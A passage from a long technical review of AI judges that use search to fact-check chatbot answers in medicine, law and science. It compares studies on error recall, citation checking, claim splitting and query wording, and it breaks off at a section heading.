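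These results depend heavily on what counts as wrong. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked 7,409 claims from a language model's answers to Chinese patients' questions against web pages. Only 0.97% of the claims were "refuted", but another 20.7% were "partially supported". If only the refuted claims count as errors, the judge in the example would have a precision of about 5%. If the partially supported ones count too, its precision would be about 59%, assuming it catches them equally well. Students with medical backgrounds made the final labels by correcting a model's suggestions, so these shares are less reliable than a clinician's count would be.

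A judge can agree with experts on most sentences and still miss most errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of AI judges and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong, though it varied widely between tasks. These results look much better than MedExpert's, but they aren't directly comparable because the review covers many other tasks, such as grading clinical notes against a scoring guide. Raw agreement is also easy to achieve when errors are rare. On the full MedExpert set, GPT-5.4 agreed with the clinicians on about 92% of sentences while missing 83% of the marked errors. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 98%. GPT-5.4's kappa is about 0.05, barely above chance.

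### The same claims with and without search

Every judge in the MedExpert study used search, so their low recall doesn't show whether search helped. Without search, they might have caught even fewer errors, or more.

The *MedScore* experiments come closer to a direct comparison. In the comparison described earlier, from the paper's first version (May 2025), GPT-4o working from memory accepted more claims than Mistral Small 3 working from retrieved passages. The difference could come from the model, the passages or both. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Mistral Small 3 from January 2025, so neither is a good guide to what current models know about medicine.

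In the version published in July 2026, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues deal with the mismatch by having one model, Mistral Small 3, judge claims both from memory and from ten retrieved passages. The comparison shows how search changes that model's verdicts, but not whether it improves them, because no clinician had marked the errors in the answers. The answers were doctors' replies rewritten by a model that was told not to change the medical advice, so most of the claims were probably true. A judge that rejects more of them may just be raising more false alarms.

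In one of their examples, a claim stated that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off physically demanding work after the removal of a ganglion cyst. The judge could answer only "true" or "false", and it answered "false" because the passages gave no general recommendation about time off. Nothing in the passages suggested that the claim was wrong, and a judge working from memory might have accepted it.

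In the *SAGE* experiments on general-knowledge questions, search helped most where the judge's knowledge was limited or out of date. If medicine follows the same pattern, search should help little with common pregnancy advice and more with rare diseases or new drugs. This is a reasonable guess, but neither MedExpert nor *MedScore* tests it.

### Is the limit structural?

Huang and colleagues argue that the low recall is a limit of the method itself, which retrieves passages and checks claims against them, and that better components won't remove it. They tried larger models, medical training, more reasoning effort and web search, but none produced a significant improvement.

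Part of the researchers' argument doesn't depend on their data. If no document addresses a claim, no retriever can find one. Other claims need several documents read together. For example, the claim that elderly patients need a lower dose might follow only from one passage linking age to weaker liver function and another linking liver function to dosage. The difficulty of combining documents could shrink as models improve, and the researchers expect better retrievers to find more of the evidence that is already in the collection.

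The data are too narrow to support the broader claim. They cover two specialties and answers from five chatbots, and most of the comparisons use a single collection published in 2024. This was hard to avoid because the researchers knew of no other public dataset of its kind as of May 2026. The small number of errors, 86, is a bigger problem. With so few, a gain in recall of ten percentage points could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the lack of a significant gain doesn't show that an upgrade didn't improve recall.

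They also tested one way of searching, in which the retriever searched once, using the claim as the query, and the judge couldn't follow up on what it read. GPT-5.4 had to rely only on the ten passages, so it may have passed some errors it recognised from its training when the passages didn't contradict them. A judge that can search again, open full documents and use its own knowledge might do better. The researchers list search agents guided by known types of error among the promising solutions.

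AI judges in medicine don't always have low recall. When Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5, it caught 67% of the errors that medical experts had confirmed, although its earlier flags had helped choose what those experts reviewed. Even so, the gap between 67% and 26% is large enough to suggest that the choice of answers, labels and method matters a great deal. The MedExpert results are good evidence against relying on this pipeline, but they only weakly suggest that every form of search will fail.

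### Testing search before paying for it

A developer can decide whether to add search to a particular product by running one judge on the same expert-labelled claims in three ways: from memory, from retrieved passages alone, and from retrieved passages with permission to use its own knowledge as well. The third test is needed because forbidding the judge from using its own knowledge could cancel out the benefit of search. The judge should have the same four labels to choose from in all three tests, because a judge that can only answer "true" or "false" may reject claims just because evidence is missing.

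The comparison needs more wrong claims than the MedExpert subset contains. A developer would need roughly 150 to 230, depending on how often the two versions disagree, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 25% to 35%. The comparison also needs ordinary correct claims in realistic proportions, because the subset made the broadest flagging rule seem to raise far fewer false alarms than it did.

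If recall is the same with and without search, search may still be worth adding because it gives clinicians a quoted source to check a flag against, which a judge working from memory does not. Timing clinicians as they review both kinds of flag would show whether the quoted passages save more time than they take to read.

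## Deciding whether to add search in law and science

The MedExpert study couldn't show whether search helps, because every judge in it searched. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) comes closer to an answer by testing five models on legal citations with and without search tools. All five caught more errors with the tools, but for some of them the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

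### Five kinds of citation error

Lawyers in American courts support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent or misdescribe these. Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting requests and checked the citations. The share of fabricated citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o releases, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so checking takes longer.

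A citation such as "Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338" gives the name of the case, then the volume, series and first page where the decision appears. Lawyers often add the page that supports their point. They may also quote the decision or state its holding, meaning the legal rule the court applied. The researchers' test, LePhantomCite, covers five errors they had seen in real filings:

| Error | Original | Altered version |
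|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183, from a series that doesn't exist |
| Wrong case name | Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338 | Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong page reference | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" |
| Misrepresented holding | Certain rules can't support a claim for retaliatory discharge | No private policy can support such a claim under Kansas law |

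The test has 1,300 excerpts, of which 1,000 come from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Half of these contain planted errors. Code altered the citations and page numbers, and a language model reworded the quotations and holdings. A senior legal expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresented holdings and agreed with 95% of the labels.

Language models wrote the other 300 excerpts, each stating a case's main holding, for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. The researchers checked them all by hand in Westlaw, a subscription legal database, and found only 42 correct. Across the whole dataset, 1,107 of 4,499 citations contain an error.

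Some of the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A judge that knows the names of the law reports can reject "Cal. Rptr. 4th" without searching, because no such series exists. An invented citation in a real filing may name an existing series and a plausible page.

The judge has to copy out the parts of each excerpt that are wrong. A flag counts as correct if the copied text contains the marked error or lies within it. This is lenient because a judge that copies out a whole sentence gets credit for finding a wrong page number in it, even if it flagged the sentence for a different reason.

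### The same judges with and without tools

Liu and colleagues ran the AI judges on 390 excerpts. With tools, a judge could look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of American court decisions), open the decision, search its text and search the web. It could take up to 30 steps and kept a written record of what it had checked. Without tools, it answered from only the excerpt and its training.

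The published recall figures imply that the test excerpts contain 314 errors. The last two columns are estimates based on that number.

| Judge | Recall, without and with tools | Precision, without and with tools | F1, without and with tools | Extra errors caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2%, 84.4% | 36.9%, 40.8% | 45.2%, 55.0% | About 80 | About 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7%, 55.1% | 14.9%, 21.1% | 20.0%, 30.5% | About 75 | About 95 |
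| Qwen3.6 27B | 31.5%, 65.0% | 45.9%, 28.9% | 37.4%, 40.0% | About 105 | About 385 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5%, 66.9% | 25.3%, 16.9% | 32.0%, 27.0% | About 75 | About 630 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1%, 41.1% | 14.6%, 12.0% | 20.7%, 18.6% | About 20 | About 300 |

Tools clearly helped GPT-5, the strongest of the five models, which caught more errors and was right more often when it flagged something. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly as many extra errors but raised more than eight extra false alarms for each extra error it caught. F1 fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, but the published margins of error overlap in both cases, so the drops may be due to chance.

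These results partly support the idea that tools help strong models and hurt weak ones, but GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest F1 without tools and gained the most from them. A model's score without search is therefore a poor guide to how well it will use search.

What a judge does after finding the case seems to matter more. GPT-5 spent 39% of its steps reading or searching decisions it had opened. Qwen3-8B spent 19% of its steps that way and nearly half looking up citations, which can expose an invented case but not a misquotation. Reading time isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini spent about a third of its steps reading or searching decisions. Gemini also tended to treat a real case as invented if it was missing from CourtListener.

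The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the documents, because the judges with tools also had more steps and a running record of their work. Either of these might have helped without any search. A version with 30 steps and no database would separate these effects.

Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Opus 4.8 model with web search and CourtListener. It had a precision of 76.1%, a recall of 62.8% and the highest F1, at 68.8%. It raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 (about 60 versus about 385) but missed more errors (about 117 versus 49). A lawyer about to file a brief might prefer GPT-5 because it misses fewer errors, but Claude Code's shorter list might be more practical for a clerk screening hundreds of filings.

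Claude Code was never run without tools, so its score doesn't show what search contributed. It also used a different model and different search instructions, and the experiment can't show which of these made it more precise.

Some of GPT-5's "false alarms" were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe. This is encouraging for checking human work. The researchers corrected the labels, but they looked for such mistakes only among GPT-5's flags, which may have given it a small advantage over the other judges.

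### Which legal errors are hardest to catch

The breakdown in Liu and colleagues' appendix doesn't support their conclusion that misrepresented holdings are the hardest errors to detect "across all systems". All figures below are recall with tools.

| Judge | Non-existent citation | Wrong case name | Wrong page reference | Misquotation | Misrepresented holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 52.8% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
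| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 93.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% | 71.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 18.9% | 78.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 100% | 96.5% | 50.9% | 64.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 26.4% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 49.1% | 18.9% | 31.0% | 45.8% |

Five of the six judges had their lowest recall on page references, while Qwen3.6 27B had slightly lower recall on holdings. Much of the difficulty with page references arises because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also reports that models accept citations that give the right case but the wrong page.

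Claude Code's 3.6% is probably about right, though it looks like a misprint, especially with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. If Claude Code had caught many more of these errors, its overall recall would have been several points higher than 62.8%.

Misrepresented holdings still deserve more attention, because a wrong holding could change the result of a case, while a wrong page number wastes the reader's time. GPT-5 missed about one in six misrepresented holdings and might miss more in a full brief. Over 60% of those in the dataset appear to come from the Dahl material, where each excerpt is a statement followed by one citation. In that material, 86% of the statements are wrong, so an AI judge could do well by flagging all of them. In a brief, the holding is often one clause in a longer argument, and most holdings are correct.

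### Real decisions attached to unsupported claims

An AI judge can miss a misrepresented holding because it never found the decision or because it misread the decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested only reading, without search. They gave seven models the full text of a real decision by New York's highest court, along with one claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, refuted it or didn't address it.

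The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A language model wrote 849 supported claims from 85 decisions, using notes from real briefs as examples of style. It then distorted them to produce claims that the decision refutes or doesn't address. Of the 3,396 claims in the full set, a quarter are supported, half are refuted and a quarter are not addressed.

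Overall accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models rejected only 2.2% of supported claims. They accepted 4.3% of refuted claims and 15.4% of claims that the decision didn't address. The table shows how often they chose the right label for each distortion.

| What the distorted claim does | Correct label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
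| Reverses the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | Refuted | 96% |
| Swaps a person or statute for another in the decision | Refuted | 91% |
| Attributes the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| Adds a plausible detail that isn't in the decision | Not found | 81% |
| Says the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses | Not found | 80% |
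| Adds a relevant precedent that the decision never cites | Not found | 72% |

An AI judge can catch a reversed outcome by finding the sentence in the decision that contradicts the claim. To catch an added precedent, it has to read the whole decision and notice that the precedent isn't there. Such mistakes matter in practice because the added case is real and on the right subject, so a reader who only confirms that it exists will find nothing wrong.

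Most current models do better than the averages suggest. Llama accepted 48.8% of the claims that the decision didn't address, while the other six models averaged 9.9%. Added precedents were barely harder for those six than unaddressed arguments. Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 3.7%, but it also seems to have written the claims, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

Some of the labels are open to dispute. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. Demir and Canbaz count a verdict of "supported" as a mistake because the claim's wording doesn't appear in the decision. A lawyer would probably accept the description, so a stricter AI judge could score higher while being less useful.

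Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. But a simple majority vote wouldn't have beaten the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, which was wrong on about 3% of the claims. On 4.7% of the claims, at least four of the seven models were wrong.

Together, the two legal studies suggest that good models can usually tell whether a decision supports a claim once they have the text. Finding and opening the right decision therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, but the studies can't show how large because they used different models and different errors.

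### An agent that reads research papers

In science, the best source for a claim is often a long paper, and the part that settles the claim may be far from the part a search engine shows. *DeepFact* describes an agent designed for this problem, which checks one sentence of a research report at a time:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five broad search queries, intended to cover different kinds of relevant documents.
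3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper language model summarises each one.
4. It writes detailed follow-up questions for each document, to recover facts that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it starts again with new queries, for up to two rounds in total. It then gives a verdict with its reasons.

One of the natural errors in *DeepFact*'s test set is a report's claim that students' positive emotions correlated with engagement at 0.798, while negative emotions reduced participation. The study it describes did report a correlation of 0.798, so a search result showing that number would seem to confirm the claim. But the study measured "achievement emotions" as a single quantity, without separating positive from negative ones. A judge would have to read how the researchers measured emotions to discover this. A follow-up question such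 as "Did the study measure negative emotions separately?" could lead the judge to that part of the study.

The researchers compared their agent with other checkers on 621 sentences, using GPT-4.1 as the main model in every checker. They counted both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as unsupported. The agent was right on 83.4% of sentences. That was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE, which reads short extracts from Google results, and 14.3 points higher than GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted for checking.

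The published precision and recall measure how well each checker recognises supported sentences. Converting them into the terms used here shows more clearly what the agent improves, though the share of errors caught is an estimate.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | About 80% | 59.4% | Negligible |
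| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | About 25% | 1.1% | $0.18 |
| *DeepFact*'s agent | 83.4% | Almost 80% | 11.8% | $1.16 |
| The same agent, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | Almost 60% | 11.0% | $0.21 |

SAFE caught about as many errors as the new agent, but it also rejected most of the true sentences. Calling every sentence "supported" would have been slightly more accurate, at about 60%. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly everything, apparently because it treated a source on the same topic as support. The new agent raised fewer false alarms than SAFE and caught more errors than GPT-Researcher.

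Checking ten related sentences together cuts the cost by more than 80%. The researchers describe the loss in quality as minor, but nearly all of it comes from missed errors. The share of errors caught falls from almost 80% to almost 60%, so the saving is not worth it if the purpose is to catch errors. The full version is expensive for long reports, at about $350 for one with 300 checkable sentences.

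### How much comes from reading whole documents?

*DeepFact* argues that checkers like SAFE fail on research reports because a single passage rarely contains all the evidence for a claim. When the passage lacks the relevant part, such a checker tends to answer "unsupported", which fits SAFE's many false alarms. The agent can also catch a missing qualifier, such as a finding that holds only for one group of patients, by asking about it directly.

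Part of SAFE's disadvantage comes from the scoring. SAFE splits a sentence into facts, and the sentence counts as unsupported if SAFE rejects any of them. If a checker correctly accepts 85% of true facts, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true sentence containing five facts only 44% of the time. The agent gives one verdict per sentence, so its mistakes don't accumulate this way.

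More computing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. GPT-Researcher's accuracy fell slightly, to 68.3%, when it had a larger search budget. Another agent, SmolAgents, used more than half as much text per sentence as the new agent and scored only 68.8%. Reading whole documents is the most plausible reason for the improvement, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't test their agent without the follow-up questions or with extracts in place of full documents.

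The labels may also inflate this agent's score. In the audits described earlier, experts revised them after reading verdicts from versions of the agent, so the labels may contain some of its mistakes.

Scores on other datasets don't have this problem, since their labels existed before the agent did. The agent agreed with 84.6% of the labels it was tested on in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbots' answers to general questions. In ExpertQA it agreed with only 55%. The researchers estimate that correcting faulty labels would raise the first two figures to 94.7% and 93.0%. But they reviewed only the cases where the agent and the label disagreed, so their review could only raise its score.

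All the checkers in the comparison used search, so the results help show which kind of search to use for science, but not whether search is worth adding.

### Why the three fields can't be ranked

GPT-5.4's recall was 17.0% on the full set of MedExpert answers, GPT-5's was 84.4% on legal citations, and *DeepFact*'s agent caught almost 80% of unsupported sentences. The tests differ in where the errors came from and how common they are, and both affect the scores, so these results don't show that judges are good at law and science and bad at medicine.

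The last column below shows the F1 of a hypothetical judge that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items in every test.

| Test | Source of the errors | Share of items that are wrong | F1 of the imaginary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpert, all answers | Natural | 2% of sentences | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | About three-quarters planted | 25% of citations | 76% |
| *DeepFact* | About half planted | About 40% of sentences | 82% |
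| Demir and Canbaz | All written for the test | 75% of claims | 87% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its F1 more than triples. Real briefs probably contain far fewer errors than the legal tests do, so a judge that seems precise in those tests could produce mostly false alarms on real briefs.

Recall depends on the kind of error, though not on the error rate in this way. A planted error changes one specific thing, while a natural error can be vague or an omission. Liu and colleagues also altered only citations they could find on CourtListener, so a judge could usually find the decision that would expose the error. There may be no such document for many of the MedExpert claims.

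## Turning an answer into claims and search queries

A judge with search can catch an error only if the claims split from the answer still contain it and the query finds a document that shows it is wrong. Splitting can hide an error by dropping the conditions around it. A query that copies a false claim's wording can miss the document that contradicts it.

### Keeping the conditions

*FActScore*'s splitting instructions use biographies as examples. A fact about someone's profession makes sense on its own, but medical advice often holds only for certain patients, doses or circumstances. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues tried these instructions on medical answers. One sentence explained what doctors might recommend if a patient's tests were rare. The splitting model turned this condition into the claim "The tests are rare", which was not in the answer. It also produced "They may recommend that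 you see a specialist", which leaves out the condition and who "they" are.

*MedScore* instructs the model to keep conditions, replace vague pronouns, turn commands into statements and leave out remarks that no document could confirm, such as expressions of sympathy. It also gives the model the surrounding answer and eight worked medical examples. For comparison, the researchers included the method from *VERISCORE* (2024), which uses a model trained to extract only verifiable claims. Two annotators then checked the claims from three answers for faults.

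| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the three answers | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid claims | 14 (19%) | 28 (72%) | 9 (90%) |
| Claims missing a condition or qualifier | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Claims unclear without their context | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Average claims per answer, all 300 answers | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

MedScore produced twice as many valid claims as FActScore and three times as many as VeriScore. But three answers is a tiny sample, and the researchers developed MedScore's instructions on the same collection of answers. VeriScore's 90% also doesn't reflect its failure to extract any claims from 44 of the 300 answers, which would have left a judge with nothing to check in them.

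The splitting method also changed the overall scores. Using the same medical collection, the same judge accepted 63% of the claims produced by MedScore's method and 45% of those produced by FActScore's. Without clinicians' labels, we can't tell which score is more accurate.

Bad splits can make a judge flag a good answer or accept a bad one. A claim invented during splitting, such as "The tests are rare", may raise a false alarm because no document supports it. A claim that has lost its condition may be so general that many documents seem to support it, and Huang, DeLucia and colleagues found that their judge tended to accept such claims. Lost conditions are probably the greater danger because they can hide bad advice.

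Words that express certainty matter too, especially in science. "The trial proves that the drug works" and "The trial suggests that the drug may work" need different evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues note that overstated claims often don't count as checkable facts, so a method that extracts only checkable facts may leave them out.

### One medical and one legal sentence

Suppose an adult asks about back pain and a chatbot replies, "If your kidneys are healthy, you can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but for no more than ten days." This is an invented example, not medical advice.

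| Bad split | Good split |
|---|---|
| Your kidneys are healthy. | Adults with healthy kidneys can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours for back pain. |
| You can take ibuprofen. | Adults with healthy kidneys should take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours for no more than ten days. |
| The dose is 400 mg. | |

No medical paper can show whether this person's kidneys are healthy. The other two claims in the bad split are so vague that a judge would probably accept them even if the chatbot had written "every two hours". The good split takes "adults" and "back pain" from the question and repeats the kidney condition in both claims. If the advice came from a particular country's guideline, the claims should also include the country and the year.

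A legal sentence packs in more kinds of information. For example: "Prosecutors can't use statements 'stemming from custodial interrogation' unless the police used safeguards to protect the right against self-incrimination. Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U.S. 436, 444 (1966)." A bad split might produce "Miranda v. Arizona is a Supreme Court case" and "Prosecutors can't use a suspect's statements". The first is true but trivial, and the second is false because the rule covers only questioning in custody. A good split separates the parts that need different checks:

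| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| 384 U.S. 436 is Miranda v. Arizona, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1966. | Look up the citation. |
| The decision in Miranda v. Arizona contains the words "stemming from custodial interrogation". | Search the text of the decision. |
| The words "stemming from custodial interrogation" appear on page 444 of volume 384 of the U.S. Reports. | Open a copy with the official page numbers. |
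| In Miranda v. Arizona, the Court held that the US Constitution bars prosecutors from using statements made during custodial interrogation unless the police used safeguards to protect the right against self-incrimination. | Read the decision. |

With this split, the judge doesn't reject a correct holding because of a wrong page number or accept a false one because the case name is real. No one seems to have measured splitting in law as *MedScore* does in medicine.

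Another option is to check whole sentences, as Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *ETRACER*. They argue that splitting introduces errors and produces units that don't match the way people read. Checking a whole sentence keeps the kidney condition attached to the dose, but a single verdict on the *Miranda* sentence wouldn't show which part was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to split the answer but show the judge the original sentence with each claim.

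### When the topic matches but the evidence doesn't

Even a well-written claim may not match the passages a search returns. Huang, Dai and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch, each of which requires a different query.

- **Different units:** As with the ibuprofen dose earlier, a passage may give a dose per kilogram where the claim gives a fixed one. Searching for the fixed adult dose in milligrams may find a passage that the judge can compare directly.
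- **Evidence spread over two passages:** In the earlier example of a lower dose for elderly patients, neither of the two passages about liver function closely resembles the claim, so the judge may need a separate search for each.
- **A narrower group:** A claim describes a drug's effect on people in general, but the trial included only men aged 18 to 65. The query should name the group the answer is meant for, because evidence from these men may not apply to a pregnant woman or an 80-year-old.

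These mismatches appear to be common. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 200 passages from each retriever in the MedExpert study. A passage counted as high quality if it covered the right subject and patient group, came from a trustworthy source, clearly supported or contradicted the claim, and wasn't badly cut. Only 14.5% of the passages from Qwen3, the best retriever, met every condition, compared with 2% from MedCPT. At those rates, ten passages from Qwen3 would include one or two good ones on average, and most sets of ten from MedCPT would include none. Qwen3's passages failed mainly because they covered the wrong condition or population or took no position on the claim. Agreement between Claude's labels and human labels was 0.86 on a sample of 50.

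### Does a false claim make a bad query?

Huang, Dai and colleagues use the claim itself as the search query, as does *VERISCORE*. Retrievers rank passages higher when they resemble the query, so a false claim could retrieve passages that share its mistaken wording. This may be why the search returned the hospital page that contributed to GPT-5.4 accepting the wrong meaning of "orthostatic hypotension".

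In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), searches using full claims about atomic nuclei returned no papers in 83 of 85 cases. The researchers switched to short queries such as "Cobalt-52 isomer half-life". The judge's instructions allowed it to refute a claim if a thorough search found no support, so badly worded queries could have led it to reject true claims.

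*Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that false claims are harder to search for. It used FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. With equal numbers of true and false claims, document search missed the evidence for 147 false claims and 82 true ones. A model that was given the right documents and had to pick out the relevant sentences missed the evidence for 330 false claims and 205 true ones.

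False claims often contain a name unrelated to the evidence against them. For the claim "Johnny Galecki only acted in NBC shows," three of the top five sentences retrieved were about *The Tonight Show*, apparently because it airs on NBC and Johnny Carson once hosted it. Among claims that named at least two people or things, Wikidata (a public database of facts) directly linked two of them in 42% of the true claims but only 23% of the false ones.

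The sentence-selection model was also trained on far fewer false claims than true ones, which may explain part of its gap. This is less likely to explain the gap in document search, which looked up names from the claim. Using separate models to find supporting and refuting sentences, then merging the results, cut the misses to 241 for false claims and 112 for true ones. But this changed the retriever rather than the query, and the models are old. The study also shows that searches miss evidence against false claims, but it doesn't show that they return passages that seem to confirm those claims.

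The clearest experiments on the effect of wording itself involve people. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) randomly assigned people to search Google for caffeine's health benefits, its health risks or both. People who searched for benefits then rated caffeine's effect on health at an average of 5.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 for those who searched for risks and 4.43 for those who searched for both. When everyone saw the same results but each group was told that a different search had produced them, the ratings didn't differ significantly. The different results, rather than the wording alone, seem to have changed people's views. An AI judge might respond differently, and caffeine does have both benefits and risks, so neither search was based on a false claim.

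Wording can also affect how a model reads evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models fixed sets of trial abstracts and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The models reached the same conclusion about X under both wordings 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they answered the same positive question twice. Changing the wording had a measurable effect, but much of the inconsistency occurred even when the wording stayed the same.

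*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against elaborate query writing. It tested a small open model on 293 general claims and compared a single search, using the claim as the query, with several more complex methods. One method wrote up to three questions about the claim, then searched again for anything still unanswered. Another answered one question at a time and put each answer into the next query, which should suit evidence spread over several passages. A third let an agent choose its own searches. None was clearly more accurate than the single search on the full document collections, and the agent showed no clear gain on another 714 claims either. In a later rerun, a simpler method that asked the model which fact was missing gained one to four percentage points.

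These results are a good reason not to assume that more searches will help. But the extra queries were meant to find missing facts, not evidence that the claim was false. The system also kept only the passages that best matched the original claim, up to eight. It could therefore drop a passage found through a differently worded query and keep one that repeated the claim.

There is little evidence that using the claim itself as the search query leads AI judges to accept false claims. No published study seems to compare queries that repeat the claim with neutral and opposing queries on errors that doctors, lawyers or scientists have marked.

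### Writing three queries

It's still sensible to avoid relying on the claim's wording, because the alternative is cheap to try. For each important claim, a judge can search in three ways:

| Query | Ibuprofen claim | *Miranda* claim |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | What dose of ibuprofen can adults with healthy kidneys take for back pain, and how often? | When can US prosecutors use statements a suspect made to the police? |
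| The opposite | Ibuprofen 400 mg every six hours unsafe for adults with healthy kidneys | Statements admissible in US courts without Miranda warnings |
| The governing source | Official ibuprofen prescribing information, adult dosage | Fifth Amendment; Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U.S. 436 |

The neutral question leaves out the part that may be wrong, here the dose and its timing. The query "Cobalt-52 isomer half-life" likewise names the property without the claimed value. The question should still keep the patient group, jurisdiction and date. *DailyReport* (2026) similarly instructs the model to keep details such as time, place, person or method in its queries.

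It's better to specify these three roles than to ask for "several queries". Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models kept repeating nearly identical searches. The search tool's instructions in *OpenFC* (2026) call for diverse, non-redundant queries, but a model can still follow them loosely.

The judge should keep some passages from each search instead of ranking them all by similarity to the claim. Such a ranking may discard the passages that the extra searches were meant to find. If the judge has room for ten passages, it could take four from the neutral search and three from each of the others.

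A judge should never rely on the opposing search alone, because someone on the web disputes almost everything. *CoVer* (2026) checks supporting passages and rejects those that merely repeat the claim or concern a different person, time or scope. Contradicting passages need the same check.

Opposing passages also help people who review the judge's work. In a study of 30 readers, Chu and colleagues found that readers caught 51.9% of contradictions when the system marked both supporting and contradicting sentences, compared with 27.9% when it linked only to whole documents and 23.4% when it marked only the supporting sentences.

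The MedExpert answers average about 51 claims each, so running three searches for every claim would take over 150 searches per answer. A developer could reserve this method for claims about doses, drug interactions, legal deadlines and other matters where an error could do serious harm. Before adopting it, they should compare it with claim-only search on the same expert-labelled claims, using the same judge and the same number of passages.

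### What claim-by-claim checking misses

An answer can be dangerous even if every claim in it is true. Suppose someone says they take a blood thinner and asks what to do about back pain. A chatbot could give the correct usual dose of ibuprofen without warning that taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. The judge would find support for every claim and give the answer a perfect score. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of checking can't measure what an answer leaves out.

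Such omissions matter to clinicians, and the recheck of MedExpert found that some of the original error marks were for missing information. In law, an answer could describe *Miranda* accurately but leave out the public-safety exception, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1984. An opposing search might find the exception, but the judge would still have to decide whether the answer should have mentioned it.

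True claims can also mislead in combination. "This drug halves the risk of stroke" and "Strokes often cause lasting disability" may both be correct, but together they suggest a large benefit even if the drug only lowers the risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, in which case most people who take it will gain nothing. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) describes a related problem in which a search for the symptoms of a disputed condition returns an accurate list, which can leave the impression that doctors agree the condition exists.

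Catching these problems requires a separate check of the whole answer. Before reading the answer, the judge can use the question and the governing source to list what a safe answer must include, such as warnings, exceptions and deadlines. It then checks the answer for each item. Jung and colleagues similarly checked whether AI-written conclusions covered the points in a Cochrane review.

To catch misleading combinations of claims, the judge can write the main message a reader would probably take from the answer and check that as an additional claim. For the stroke drug, the message might be "Most people who take this drug will benefit", which the trial results would contradict. This depends on the judge guessing correctly how people will read the answer, and there seems to be no test of how well models do that in specialist fields. Until there is, an expert should review any problem found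 this way before it counts as an error.

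## Choosing where to search when expert sources are closed or missing

A well-written query still fails if the collection lacks the document that would settle the claim, or if the judge can't open it. Many leading journals charge for access, and some questions have no published answer. In both cases the search gives the judge no useful results, just as it would if the chatbot had made the claim up.

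### Three reasons for an empty search

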